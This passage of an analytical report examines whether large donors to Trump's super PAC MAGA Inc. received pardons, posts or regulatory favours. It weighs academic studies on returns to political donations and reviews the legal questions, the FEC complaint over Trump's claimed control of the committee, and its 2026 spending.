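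The second case concerns Julio Herrera Velutini, a Venezuelan-Italian banker whom prosecutors had charged with bribing the governor of Puerto Rico in 2020. His daughter Isabela gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million in late 2024, while the case was pending, and had given $3.5 million in total by the end of 2025. Herrera Velutini hired a former personal lawyer of Trump's, who argued that the prosecution was political. Top Justice Department officials then authorised a plea to a misdemeanour, overruling career prosecutors who wanted a harsher sentence. The plea reduced his maximum prison sentence from more than 20 years to one. Trump pardoned him in January 2026.

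A Justice Department spokeswoman told the Times that the plea deal went through the proper channels and that no donation to MAGA Inc. influenced it. John Keller, who oversaw the division handling the case before he resigned over a different prosecution, said politics appeared to have decided the outcome. Isabela Herrera declined to comment.

It is hard to separate the effect of the gift from that of the lawyer. Trump often says that prosecutors have pursued him for political reasons, so his former lawyer might have succeeded by making the same argument for a client, even without a donation. Trump also pardoned Wanda Vázquez, the former governor in the case. Senate Democrats list Isabela Herrera's gift as Vázquez's connection to Trump, but Vázquez's pardon is also consistent with Trump rejecting the whole prosecution.

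The Campaign Legal Center has asked for an investigation into whether Isabela Herrera's father supplied the $3.5 million donated in her name. She was 25, and her only earlier political donation was $20 to the Democrat Pete Buttigieg, according to the center's *Inside the Pardon Playbook*. Nobody has shown that her father supplied the money, but if he did, it was an illegal gift in another person's name, whatever happened to his case.

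Criticism of Trump's pardons has also come from the right. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Trump’s sordid pardon economy* described a marketplace of "cronies and cash", though it said that other presidents, including Bill Clinton and Joe Biden, had also abused the pardon power. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Pardons, Inc* (2026) went further and described the pardon system as an auction. But most of Trump's pardons went to people convicted over the January 6 Capitol riot, and the same Democrats say he pardoned them mainly for political reasons.

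### Posts for Landa and Isaacman

Trump formally nominated Benjamin Landa, the nursing home operator, as ambassador to Hungary in January 2026, but Yourish and colleagues had already listed him among the ambassadors and nominees on 22 December. Trump had therefore chosen him within about four months of Landa's $5 million gift in August.

The Times listed 15 ambassadors or nominees who had given to Trump's causes after the election, or whose families had. Landa appeared with only $250,000 because the survey's data predated his $5 million donation. Four others on the list had also given $250,000, including the choices for Argentina and the Netherlands. If $250,000 was enough, Landa had no obvious need to add $5 million to get the Hungary post. He may have wanted to improve his chances, or to support Trump regardless of the post.

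Presidents of both parties have long made donors ambassadors, so such appointments are weaker evidence of a new kind of exchange than the pardons are. But the number of donors appointed seems to have grown. The Times found that at least 32 of Trump's picks for various positions, or their companies or families, had given $250,000 or more to his causes after the election. Some may have given only after he picked them. Bernie Navarro, a mortgage lender and nominee for ambassador to Peru, said that his $1 million for the inauguration had nothing to do with wanting the job.

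Trump first chose Jared Isaacman to run NASA in December 2024, withdrew the nomination at the end of May 2025 and nominated him again that November. Isaacman gave MAGA Inc. $1 million in June 2025 and another $1 million in September. These gifts can't explain why Trump chose him the first time, but both came between the withdrawal and the second nomination.

Another explanation is Trump's relationship with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX flew Isaacman to space. Trump dropped Isaacman just before his public quarrel with Musk and renominated him after relations had improved. Isaacman also had relevant experience as a private astronaut, which Trump had presumably considered before any of the money reached MAGA Inc.

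### Rules, loans and enforcement

The clearest sequence among the regulatory cases involves Reynolds American, a cigarette maker that gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in April 2026. Two days later, according to Crosby and Sims, its executives met Trump at one of his golf courses and complained about a ban on fruit-flavoured vapes. Trump called the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the meeting ended. Within a week, Reynolds and other tobacco companies had permission to sell the vapes, and the FDA commissioner reportedly resigned in protest.

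Unlike most of the others, this case links a donor's request to a president's call and then to a decision. It is still uncertain whether Reynolds would have got the meeting without the gift, and whether Trump would have acted anyway. He was already sympathetic, having promised during his 2024 campaign to "save" vaping.

Extremity Care sells expensive bandages known as skin substitutes. It gave $5 million in February 2025, when a Biden administration rule was about to limit Medicare's coverage of such products. Six days later, Trump criticised the rule on social media. According to the Times, an Extremity executive then lobbied him at a donor dinner in March. In April, the administration delayed the rule until January 2026, and it later withdrew the rule. The company or an affiliate also gave $2.5 million to the ballroom after the delay.

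Trump's post came before the March dinner, so the executive's lobbying there can't have prompted it, but the gift itself or unreported contact might have. The delay also helped every other company selling similar products, including any that had given nothing.

The evidence is weaker in other cases. On 26 May 2026, the FDA accused the drug company QOL Medical in a letter of misleading health care providers about one of its products, and gave it 15 days to respond. Within that time, the company's chief executive gave MAGA Inc. $1 million. The FDA had taken no further action by July, but this is thin evidence of a favour, since many such letters may lead to nothing more.

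Phillip Sarofim, an investor, gave $1 million on 21 August 2026. Nineteen days later, the government's Export-Import Bank increased its loan for CesiumAstro, a satellite equipment company he backs, to $280 million. But the bank had already approved $185 million by January, and a loan that large usually takes longer than 19 days to arrange. Sarofim had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, so any link could date from that earlier gift. When there are many gifts and many government decisions, some will fall close together by chance.

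### Replies from the White House and donors

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston rejected the idea that donors got special treatment. She told the Times that Trump's only motivation was to improve Americans' lives and that his donors "should be celebrated, not attacked". When the January filing came out, the White House referred questions about the gifts to MAGA Inc., Schouten reported.

The SEC said that politics had played no part in its decisions on crypto companies. Palantir, the software company, told a Democratic senator that it had neither sought nor been offered special consideration for its $10 million ballroom gift. Some donors on the Times list said they hadn't benefited, and others didn't dispute that they had.

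Harrison Fields, a former Trump spokesman whose lobbying firm has represented MAGA Inc. donors, said that money helps a client get "a seat at the table". He denied that anyone had coerced the donors and called their gifts business decisions. Kim Rivers, head of the marijuana retailer Trulieve, urged Trump in several meetings to loosen federal restrictions on cannabis. He did so in December 2025. Her company had given $750,000 to the inauguration. She declined to say whether she would have got those meetings without the donation.

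### The missing comparison

To find out whether giving helps, one would need to know how often people who didn't give got similar benefits. The Times survey fills only the top half of the necessary table:

| | Benefited | Did not benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave $250,000 or more | At least 197 | At most 149 |
| Similar people and companies that gave less or nothing | Unknown | Unknown |

If 57% of similar non-donors had also benefited, the gifts would have made no visible difference. That is plausible under the survey's broad definition. A tax cut or a looser drilling rule helps every company it covers, and large companies in regulated industries usually benefit from at least one of a new administration's decisions.

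Political Wire's *Who Is Cutting $1 Million Checks to MAGA Inc?* (2026) cites a CNN report that at least four of the five donors of $1 million or more in one monthly filing had federal contracts or policies they wanted to influence. This figure has the same problem, because many people who can spare $1 million run businesses that deal with the government.

A report from the office of Senator Murphy, a Democrat, comes closer to comparing donors with non-donors. A researcher at Public Citizen wrote its foreword. According to the report, one-fifth of 122 corporations for which the administration had dropped enforcement actions had given to Trump's inauguration. The other 98 or so had not given to that fund, although some may have given elsewhere.

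A comparison also needs the companies whose cases continued. If one-fifth of them had also given, donors and non-donors would have had the same chance of having their cases halted. If only one in twenty had given, donors would have had a much better chance. The report's figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

In *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* (2026), the progressive group Public Citizen counted $210.5 million in contributions from corporations whose federal cases the administration had cancelled. The total includes pledges and money for other super PACs aligned with Trump, so not all of it went to MAGA Inc. It doesn't show whether the contributions led the administration to cancel the cases.

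Another difficulty is that donors often support politicians who already agree with them. In 2017, people suspected that Trump was repaying energy companies for nearly $1 million in campaign donations. The economist Jörg Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017) that Trump had backed the industry from the start of his campaign, so nobody knew "what would have happened if these corporations hadn't donated". After the 2024 election, about two dozen companies with interests in oil, gas and coal gave Trump's causes at least $41 million, but his drilling policies are still roughly what he promised voters.

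The surveys could also miss some benefits. Three people involved in Trump's fundraising told the Times that major donors feared he would attack them, or use the government against them, if they gave nothing or less than their rivals. A company that pays to avoid punishment benefits if it is left alone, but a list of favourable decisions would not include that benefit.

Giving doesn't always protect a donor. The poultry producer Pilgrim's Pride gave $5 million to Trump's inaugural fund, its largest donation. The administration withdrew a proposed salmonella rule that would have affected the company, and regulators let its parent, JBS, list shares in New York. But in November 2025, Trump ordered an investigation of JBS and three other meat packers for alleged price fixing.

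### Tariff exemptions in Trump's first term

One academic study avoids much of the comparison problem by looking at companies that all asked the same office for the same thing. From 2018, the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually covering about $550 billion of imports a year. Companies could apply to the Office of the United States Trade Representative for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in January 2025, compares the outcomes of these applications with the applicants' political donations and lobbying.

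The researchers examined 7,015 applications, of which officials had approved 1,022, or 14.6%. The approval rate was 18.5% for companies that had given significant sums to Republicans and 11.2% for those that had given mainly to Democrats, according to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain. Republican donors were therefore about two-thirds more likely to succeed. Companies that spent more on lobbying also did better.

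Fotak and colleagues concluded that the pattern points to an exchange of favours. The main alternative they considered was that donors get more chances to explain their case, so officials make better-informed decisions about them. That could account for Republican donors' higher success rate, but it doesn't easily explain why giving to Democrats lowered a company's chances, because those donations don't make an application less informative.

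The study still can't prove that donations caused the approvals. Companies chose whom to support, and those that preferred Republicans may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers didn't measure. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers noted that applications that met the official criteria also did better. They added that their results cover one administration and that they were only starting to get data on exemptions under Biden.

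Even if donations caused the whole difference, they were far from a guarantee of success, since more than four in five applications from the Republican donors failed.

### Close elections and company profits

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies gain when a candidate they funded wins. They concentrated on very close elections, where small accidents can decide the result. Companies that funded a narrow winner should resemble companies that funded a narrow loser in most other ways, so a later difference in their share prices would suggest that the winner's backers gained from the victory. Comparing donors across all elections would be misleading, because companies like to back likely winners and successful companies may be better at spotting them.

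They found no such difference on average, and wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that there was "little evidence" that corporate donations distort policy in firms' favour. They accepted that individual cases might be troubling. The Public Affairs Council, an association that defends corporate PACs, welcomed the result but acknowledged that the study had limited data from the years after *Citizens United*.

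Share prices are a poor way to detect small favours. Suppose a company worth $10 billion gives a candidate $10,000 and gets a decision worth $10 million in return. The decision is worth a thousand times the donation, but it raises the company's value by only 0.1%, which ordinary daily price movements would easily hide. The study is therefore good evidence against donations making companies much more valuable, but weaker evidence against smaller favours that still make a donation worthwhile.

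Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used share prices and reached a different conclusion. The paper looked at close special elections for Congress, which happen at irregular times and so are less likely to coincide with other political news. Companies that had funded the winners gained 1.7% to 6.8% in value relative to those that had funded the losers. There are few close special elections, so a handful of unusual results could greatly change that estimate.

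*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around major changes in the rules on political money. If donations brought very high returns, companies that suddenly lost the chance to give should have fallen in value. The changes affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving but had no apparent effect on share prices.

Researchers who looked directly at government decisions have been more likely to find a return on donations. In *Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets*, a preliminary draft, Yu (2020) compared property developers who had supported narrowly elected mayors with those who had backed narrow losers. Yu found that donating about $1,000 to a winner raised a developer's sales of new construction by 12%.

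In Brazil, *The Spoils of Victory* (2015) found that public works companies could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donation when a ruling-party candidate they had funded won a seat in Congress. Brazil's politics and contracting rules differ from those of the United States, so the ratio doesn't apply there. But both studies show how a donation can bring a large return to a particular business without adding much to the value of companies in general.

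### An experiment on access

The best evidence that donors get more access comes from a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would learn that the visitors were donors and which would learn only that they were constituents.

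In a randomized experiment, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that the visitors were donors. Because each office received its description of the visitors at random, the difference can't be due to donors being better informed, better connected or closer to the politician's views. The experiment measured who attended the meetings and did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

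The Times survey shows a similar pattern with much larger donations. At least 100 of its 346 donors had attended exclusive events with Trump, travelled abroad with him, or both. Some of them, such as the chief executives of Apple and Nvidia, would probably have met any president. For others, the link between donating and access is clear, because MAGA Inc. invited people who gave $1 million or more to dinners with Trump.

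### How far the studies apply to gifts of $5 million

Two differences between MAGA Inc.'s donors and the companies in the close-election studies make it more plausible that a large gift to MAGA Inc. would bring a return. A corporate PAC can give a candidate for Congress only $10,000 per election cycle, so a $5 million gift is 500 times as large. A member of Congress also has only one vote among 535, while the president can grant a pardon alone and appoints the people who run most federal agencies.

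However, Trump cannot run for president again, so a gift to his super PAC is less useful to him personally than a similar gift would be to a first-term president or to a candidate who badly needs money in a close race. It can still help him keep influence over his party. He may also value it as a sign of loyalty, since people involved in the fundraising told the Times that he closely tracks which companies have given and how much.

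The tariff study is a better guide because it concerns the same president and decisions that executive officials made about individual companies. Its finding that officials favoured supporters and disadvantaged opponents also matches what fundraisers said about donors' fears in the second term. But the donations it studied were limited in size and went to the party's politicians, not to a super PAC devoted to Trump. Multiplying the result by 500 also wouldn't predict the effect of a $5 million donation, because a donor's chance of approval can't exceed 100%.

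Limits on donations also make their effects harder to isolate. *Spillovers from regulating corporate campaign contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) found that caps on PAC gifts push companies' money into other political spending, such as lobbying. A company that gives a candidate $10,000 may therefore be spending far more to influence the same decision. MAGA Inc.'s donors face no cap, but many of them also lobby, so the effect of their donations is also hard to isolate when they receive favourable decisions.

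The surveys and the academic work agree most clearly that donors get access. They also agree, with less certainty, that Trump's officials have treated political supporters better than opponents. They differ on how reliably donors benefit. A list of successful donors can make a benefit look almost automatic, but the close-election results and the high failure rate of tariff exemption requests suggest that many donors get no measurable benefit.

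A direct test of whether MAGA Inc.'s donors were favoured would need records of who succeeded and who failed among many applicants for the same kind of decision. Tariff exemptions in Trump's second term could allow such a test. Pardons could too, if researchers had a full list of applicants and details of their cases, but the cases differ so much that fair comparisons would be difficult.

### Access, influence and bribery

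A donor has access if officials listen to their case. A donation has influence if it leads officials to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An official commits bribery if they corruptly seek or accept something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. A donation can therefore change a decision without anyone committing a crime, and taking a bribe is a crime even if the official would have made the same decision anyway.

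The Supreme Court has made bribery especially hard to prove when the payment is a political donation. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), a case about extortion by an elected official, it held that a campaign contribution was illegal only if the official took it in return for an explicit promise to act or not to act. The Court reasoned that politicians constantly help supporters and raise money from them, so a looser rule would make ordinary politics a crime.

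*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) narrowed what counts as an official act under federal bribery law. Arranging a meeting or hosting an event isn't enough, so selling access alone generally isn't bribery. Pressing another official to make a particular decision can count as an official act. Trump's meeting with the Reynolds executives would not meet the test, but his call to the FDA might if he pressed for the change. Prosecutors would still have to show that he had agreed to act in return for the $5 million, and no published evidence shows that.

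Fotak and colleagues use "quid pro quo" to mean a statistical pattern of rewards, whereas a court would need proof of a particular exchange between particular people. The public's idea of corruption is broader still, and often includes legal favouritism and lobbying, as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out.

That gap matters for both campaign finance law and criminal cases. The Supreme Court allows limits on political money only if they target quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. *The appearance and the reality of quid pro quo corruption* (Robertson, Winkelman and colleagues, 2016) set out to test that standard. In *Citizens United*, the Court said that influence over elected officials, or access to them, did not by itself make those officials corrupt. Under current law, evidence that MAGA Inc.'s donors bought access would therefore not be enough to justify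 a cap on what they give.

Presidential immunity would be another obstacle to a criminal case against Trump himself. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers, which include the power to pardon, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Donors have no such immunity, so prosecutors could charge someone who paid for a pardon or a rule change, but they would need messages or witnesses to show what the donor had offered. The Justice Department, whose leaders Trump can fire, would also have to bring the case. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to file a bribery charge, so a later administration could still investigate gifts that MAGA Inc. received in 2025.

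## Trump's part in raising and directing the money

Trump headlined MAGA Inc.'s fundraisers, and in August 2026 he began telling reporters that he also controlled its money. A president may headline a super PAC's fundraiser if he is careful about what he asks for, but he may not control the super PAC. In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Trump controlled MAGA Inc. The agency had too few commissioners to open an investigation.

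### Dinners at $1 million a seat

The fundraising events began soon after Trump returned to office. In early March 2025, Wired reported that people were paying millions to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, his club in Florida. On 4 April, CBS News reported that he was headlining a super PAC dinner at $1 million a person while share prices fell over his tariffs. In its complaint, the Campaign Legal Center cites both articles and describes Trump as a regular headliner at MAGA Inc. events, including candlelight dinners at Mar-a-Lago and events with a six-figure entrance fee.

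Guests who bought a ticket got to spend time in a room with the president. Elizabeth Fago attended a dinner before Trump pardoned her son, probably the one CBS described or another within days of it. The Extremity Care executive lobbied Trump at an earlier dinner, in March. Both appeared in reporting on donors who later received favourable decisions, so they may not be typical. Others may have come because they admired Trump or wanted to meet the other guests.

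The dinners continued in 2026. In June, Bloomberg Government described a "MAGA dinner" as hard for lobbyists to get into. MAGA Inc. reported receipts of $111.6 million for the first seven months of the year. Only $8.1 million arrived by the end of February and $3.0 million in July, so the committee raised about $100 million between March and June. The June dinner fell in that period, but a few very large gifts could account for much of the money. The Winklevoss twins' $10 million alone was a tenth of the total. In July, the only donors were two companies, GEO Reentry Services and Florida Crystals, and a fifth of the month's receipts was bank interest.

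### What a president may do at a fundraiser

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 banned federal candidates and officeholders from soliciting soft money (money outside the federal limits and source bans). Super PACs did not exist then. In a 2011 advisory opinion requested by two Democratic super PACs, the FEC said an officeholder may attend a super PAC's fundraiser, speak at it and appear as its featured guest, even if others there ask for unlimited sums. It said the officeholder could personally ask for no more than $5,000, and only from donors who could give to an ordinary PAC.

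The FEC's definition of soliciting covers implicit requests and recommendations to give, as well as direct appeals. If an officeholder approves an invitation that asks for larger sums, the invitation must make clear that the request does not come from him.

Trump can legally speak and pose for photographs at a dinner for which MAGA Inc.'s staff have sold seats at $1 million each. He would break the ban if he called a guest beforehand and asked for the $1 million. The ticket price therefore can't show that he did anything unlawful. An investigator would need to know what he, or his agents on his behalf, said to donors.

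This may be why the Campaign Legal Center mentions the dinners only as background to its complaint, which is about who decides how MAGA Inc. uses its money.

### "This is my money that I control"

Trump made three of the four statements below before the complaint. The fourth comes from *Trump Is Violating Campaign-Finance Law in Plain Sight* (Sellers, 2026), a commentary that is hostile to Trump but quotes him directly.

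| Date in 2026 | Setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Interview with Punchbowl News | "Not my allies, I control it" |
| 21 August | Speaking to reporters before boarding Air Force One | He would spend "a lot of that money" on good Republican candidates |
| 4 September | Oval Office press conference | "This is my money that I control" |
| 6 October | Announcement about advertisements | He would pay partly with "money I raised for MAGA, Inc." |

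In the August interview (which the complaint misdates to 2027), Trump corrected a journalist who had described MAGA Inc. as a super PAC controlled by his allies. He added that he could spend its money on "pretty much anything I want".

In September, a reporter asked when MAGA Inc. would start spending on Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, and Trump replied that it already had. Asked how he decided what to spend and when, he said, "I sit down and I say, 'let's do this, let's do that.'" He also discussed using the fund in the 2028 presidential election.

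Trump was mostly describing spending that had not happened yet. By the end of July, MAGA Inc. had reported $17,900.88 in independent expenditures for 2026. Sellers put midterm spending by the committee and its affiliates at more than $240 million between early September and late October.

The October statement is different because it announces a particular decision. The government had originally financed "Patriotic Ads" with taxpayers' money. After a controversy over that, Trump wrote that he had "decided" to do the ads and pay for them himself and with MAGA Inc.'s money. An investigator could compare that announcement with the committee's payments and its staff's messages from the same days.

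### Did MAGA Inc. have close to a billion dollars?

Trump also said on 4 September that he had "close to a billion dollars in the super PAC" and would allocate $400 million or $500 million of it to the midterms. MAGA Inc. had reported $403.5 million on hand at the end of July, less than half the total he gave.

The committee would have had to raise almost $600 million in the five weeks between that date and Trump's remark. It raised nearly $49 million from the start of August to 14 October, so it can't have held more than about $452 million when he spoke. He may have been thinking of his whole political operation, but that would also fall far short of his figure. The Republican National Committee and Trump's other committees held about $179 million at the end of 2025, which would bring the total to about $631 million.

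Trump's spending plan was more realistic than the balance he stated. Allocating $400 million would have used nearly all of MAGA Inc.'s money, and $500 million would have been more than it had.

### The complaint's argument

The complaint names Trump, MAGA Inc. and its treasurer, Charles Gantt. The argument has three premises:

1. A federal officeholder may not solicit, direct or spend soft money in connection with a federal election.
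2. A body that an officeholder controls may not raise or spend soft money either.
3. Trump, who is a federal officeholder, has said that he controls MAGA Inc.

A finding that Trump controlled MAGA Inc. would affect far more than the advertisements he chose. If he controlled the committee throughout, it could not lawfully accept corporate gifts or gifts above the ordinary limits, which make up nearly all of the $400 million. If he took control only in August 2026, most of the money had already arrived lawfully, and the violation would involve what MAGA Inc. raised and spent afterwards.

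Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center called it "a clear-cut violation of campaign finance law". The group's *President Trump Must Be Held Accountable for Illegally Directing MAGA Inc.'s Spending* says the ban exists because donors who can give unlimited sums to an organization a politician runs can buy influence over that politician.

The soft-money ban applies to Trump because he holds office, even though he was not on the ballot. The complaint does not depend on showing that MAGA Inc. coordinated its advertising with the candidates it supported. Such coordination would be a separate violation with its own tests, and as Sellers notes, a claim of control doesn't prove it.

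### How firm the ban is

The ban covers a president because federal election law counts the presidency as a federal office. It also covers the money in MAGA Inc.'s account. Although MAGA Inc. reports its donors to the FEC, money is exempt only if it also complies with the contribution limits and the rules on who may give, and a $5 million cheque from a company complies with neither.

In everyday English, someone who decides what a committee buys is directing its money, but the FEC's regulation uses "direct" to mean guiding a person who already wants to give towards a particular recipient. Trump's remarks about choosing candidates don't obviously fit that definition. But the law also forbids an officeholder to "spend" soft money, and forbids a body under his control to raise or spend it, so the complaint can succeed without showing that Trump directed money in the FEC's sense. It would then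 depend almost entirely on whether he really controls MAGA Inc.

### The FEC's test for control

The FEC's regulation lists ten factors for deciding whether a politician established, finances, maintains or controls an organisation. No single factor is decisive, and the commissioners are supposed to look at the whole relationship. These five seem most relevant to MAGA Inc.:

| Factor | Public evidence |
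|---|---|
| Authority over the organisation, by formal rules or informal practice | Trump says he decides what it spends |
| Power to appoint or remove the people who run it | Trump reportedly questioned their performance; nothing published shows that he can remove them |
| Staff in common, or former staff | Its manager, James Blair, used to be a senior White House official |
| Arranging for others to give it large sums | Trump headlines its fundraisers and says he raised its money |
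| An active role in setting it up | It registered two days after his election and took over an earlier pro-Trump committee's leftover money |

MAGA Inc.'s registration names no sponsoring politician, but the FEC's test also considers informal practice. Trump could therefore still count as controlling the committee if Blair and the others do what he tells them.

Trump says he is in charge, which makes the case unusual, but the other evidence of his control is fairly weak. Former aides run super PACs for many politicians, and the FEC expressly allows politicians to appear at super PAC fundraisers. The timing of the registration shows that MAGA Inc. was built around Trump, but not that he built it. If these three facts established control, much of the super PAC system would be illegal.

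### Whether Trump was boasting

Trump might have been claiming more power than he had, since he doesn't sound like someone who works closely with the committee's accounts. His billion-dollar figure was more than twice the actual balance. He also told reporters in September that he would be "making contributions to various campaigns", which MAGA Inc. could not legally do with this money.

According to Sellers, Reuters reported on 17 October that Trump was dissatisfied with how MAGA Inc. was spending and with the people running it. That could mean they were making decisions without him, or equally that he was in control and unhappy with their work.

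However, Trump repeated the claim over two months and in different settings. In August he rejected a description that would have been legally safer for him, in September he explained how he made the decisions, and in October he announced a decision. A person can also control a fund without knowing its balance or the legal term for what it buys.

The statements seem strong enough to justify an investigation, which requires much less than proof, but they alone would be a poor basis for a final finding. Messages between Trump and Blair, instructions to advertising firms and sworn staff testimony would show whether anyone at MAGA Inc. waited for Trump's approval, and whether anyone ever refused him.

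Two former FEC commissioners, Trevor Potter and Ellen Weintraub, argued in the Washington Post on 29 October that Trump's claims of control violate the law. Sellers stresses that one is a Republican and the other a Democrat. Their experience gives their legal analysis some weight, but neither is neutral. Potter is president of the Campaign Legal Center, which filed the complaint, and Trump dismissed Weintraub from the FEC in early 2025.

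### Constitutional objections

The Supreme Court upheld the ban on officeholders raising and spending soft money in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). A lawyer for Trump could argue that *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org* have since removed the reason for the ban, at least when a president is not running and the money helps other people.

Unlimited donations to a group like MAGA Inc. are lawful because the group is separate from the politician it supports. If Trump decides what MAGA Inc. buys, a $5 million donation to it gives him $5 million to use for his political aims. That looks a lot like a gift to a politician, which the government may still limit. Stronger evidence that Trump controls the fund therefore weakens any defence based on the rulings on independent groups.

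He could also cite the Court's 2026 decision to end the limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, which Datoc and Quarshie noted was widely seen as a win for Republicans. The decision suggests that the Court is willing to strike down long-standing rules on political money. But parties raise the money for this spending under contribution limits that don't apply to MAGA Inc. Unless the Court overturns *McConnell* in a later case, the FEC and the lower courts have to apply it.

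### How the FEC decides a complaint

After someone files a sworn complaint, the people it names have 15 days to respond. The FEC's lawyers then recommend what to do. Staff can investigate only if at least four commissioners vote that there is reason to believe someone broke the law. Four must vote again to find probable cause. The agency then tries to negotiate a settlement, which usually includes a fine. If the talks fail, it needs four votes to sue.

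No more than three of the FEC's six commissioners may belong to one party, so neither party can punish its opponents alone. This also means cases often end with no decision on what the law means. In an earlier case, the Campaign Legal Center and others accused Trump's campaign of soliciting soft money. A motion to dismiss that allegation as a matter of the agency's discretion failed by two votes to three, according to the FEC's *MUR #7609*. The three commissioners who voted against dismissal were also too few to pursue the allegation, even if they had all wanted to.

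The Campaign Legal Center also filed a complaint against Trump under the soft-money ban over MAGA Inc.'s predecessor. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* describes the allegation that he and Save America, his leadership PAC, broke the ban by moving $60 million to the older committee. The first transfer came in October 2022, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Partners with NRDC Action Votes to File Supplemental FEC Complaint*. That money came from a committee Trump openly ran, while the 2026 complaint concerns money that donors gave directly to a super PAC. The 2026 complaint also includes Trump's own description of the super PAC as his, which the older complaint lacked.

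### Two commissioners and 307 cases

The FEC still had only two commissioners in late 2026, so it could not act on the complaint. It had lost its quorum when Allen Dickerson, a Republican, resigned in spring 2025. Trump then waited more than nine months to nominate anyone, as NOTUS reported in *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). In February 2026 he chose two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson.

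Democratic senators objected that Trump had nominated no Democrats. In a letter released by Senator Padilla's office as *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, they said this added to their fear that he would interfere with open cases about his own campaign. The FEC's Democratic chair, Shana Broussard, still urged the Senate to act on both nominees. "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four," Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*.

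The Republican Senate did not act on the nominations until after Republicans lost the midterms. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that ten former Republican commissioners then warned that Democrats might block the two nominees indefinitely after taking over the Senate in January. One of the ten, Sean Cooksey, had left the FEC to work for Vice President JD Vance. The nominees had an hour-long hearing on 17 November (Greenwood, 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*).

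On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee sent both of Trump's FEC nominations to the full Senate on a party-line vote. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, thought confirmation was likely because Republicans still held 53 seats.

Confirming Trump's two nominees would give the FEC the four members it needs to vote on the complaint. All four, two from each party, would have to agree to investigate him. The agency also has an enforcement backlog, which grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). Nearly a third of those cases are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case, so commissioners would have good reason to take them first.

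### Where the complaint stands

The complaint was still pending in early December 2026. No public reply from Trump, the White House or MAGA Inc. has emerged, but they may have responded privately to the FEC, which doesn't publish responses until it closes a case.

Federal law also lets the Campaign Legal Center go to court if the FEC fails to act on its complaint within 120 days. Watchdog groups took that step when the agency lacked a quorum in 2020, according to the news outlet The Fulcrum. The complaint cites web pages visited on 10 September 2026, so the Center filed it that day or later, and the waiting period can't end before about 8 January 2027.

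A judge would first order the FEC to act, and the group could sue Trump and MAGA Inc. directly only if the FEC still did nothing. Without a quorum, the FEC could not obey the order or, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, defend itself in court. Confirming Stow and Woodson could therefore make a direct lawsuit less likely, because a working commission could vote on the complaint, even if only to dismiss it. The group would also have to show that the violation had harmed it. Plaintiffs in such cases often argue that they were denied information about who paid for political spending, but that is hard to argue about a committee that names its donors.

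The Justice Department can still bring criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations, as Garrett points out, but is very unlikely to do so before Trump leaves office in January 2029. The five-year statute of limitations on the conduct he described in August and September 2026 expires in the same months of 2031.

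## How the money was spent in 2026

In January 2026 MAGA Inc. said that its money would help candidates who support Trump's agenda. Since the 2024 election it had spent money on only one race, the Tennessee special election of December 2025. It spent about $1.7 million there, $844,000 to support the Republican, Matt Van Epps, and $846,000 to oppose the Democrat, Aftyn Behn, according to PaidForPolitics. Van Epps won by about 9 points, compared with his Republican predecessor's margin of more than 21 points in 2024.

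By the end of July 2026, after most states had held their primaries, MAGA Inc. had saved most of its money and reported less than $18,000 in independent expenditures for the year. It had paid out another $12.5 million for other purposes, and some of that could have reached primaries through other groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported early in the year that Trump meant to act as a kingmaker, funding loyalists and punishing Republican lawmakers who had crossed him. His allies also expected to save money for the last two months and then spend it on the races that needed it most.

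### From $304 million to $3.5 million

MAGA Inc.'s report of 3 December 2026 accounts for the year up to 23 November:

| Summary line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on 1 January 2026 | $304,395,525.76 |
| Plus receipts | $170,301,294.10 |
| Minus disbursements | $471,204,500.05 |
| Cash on 23 November 2026 | $3,492,319.81 |

The committee listed no debts. Comparing this report with the one for July shows when the money came in and went out:

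| Period in 2026 | Receipts | Disbursements | Balance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $108.6 million | $12.4 million | $400.6 million |
| July | $3.0 million | $0.1 million | $403.5 million |
| 1 August to 14 October | $48.7 million | $287.9 million | $164.3 million |
| 15 October to 23 November | $9.9 million | $170.7 million | $3.5 million |

About 97% of the year's spending came after July. News reports said that MAGA Inc. spent $170 million in the last three weeks of the campaign. That figure covers 40 days, half of them after the election, but it is roughly right for those three weeks because the largest payments went out in late October.

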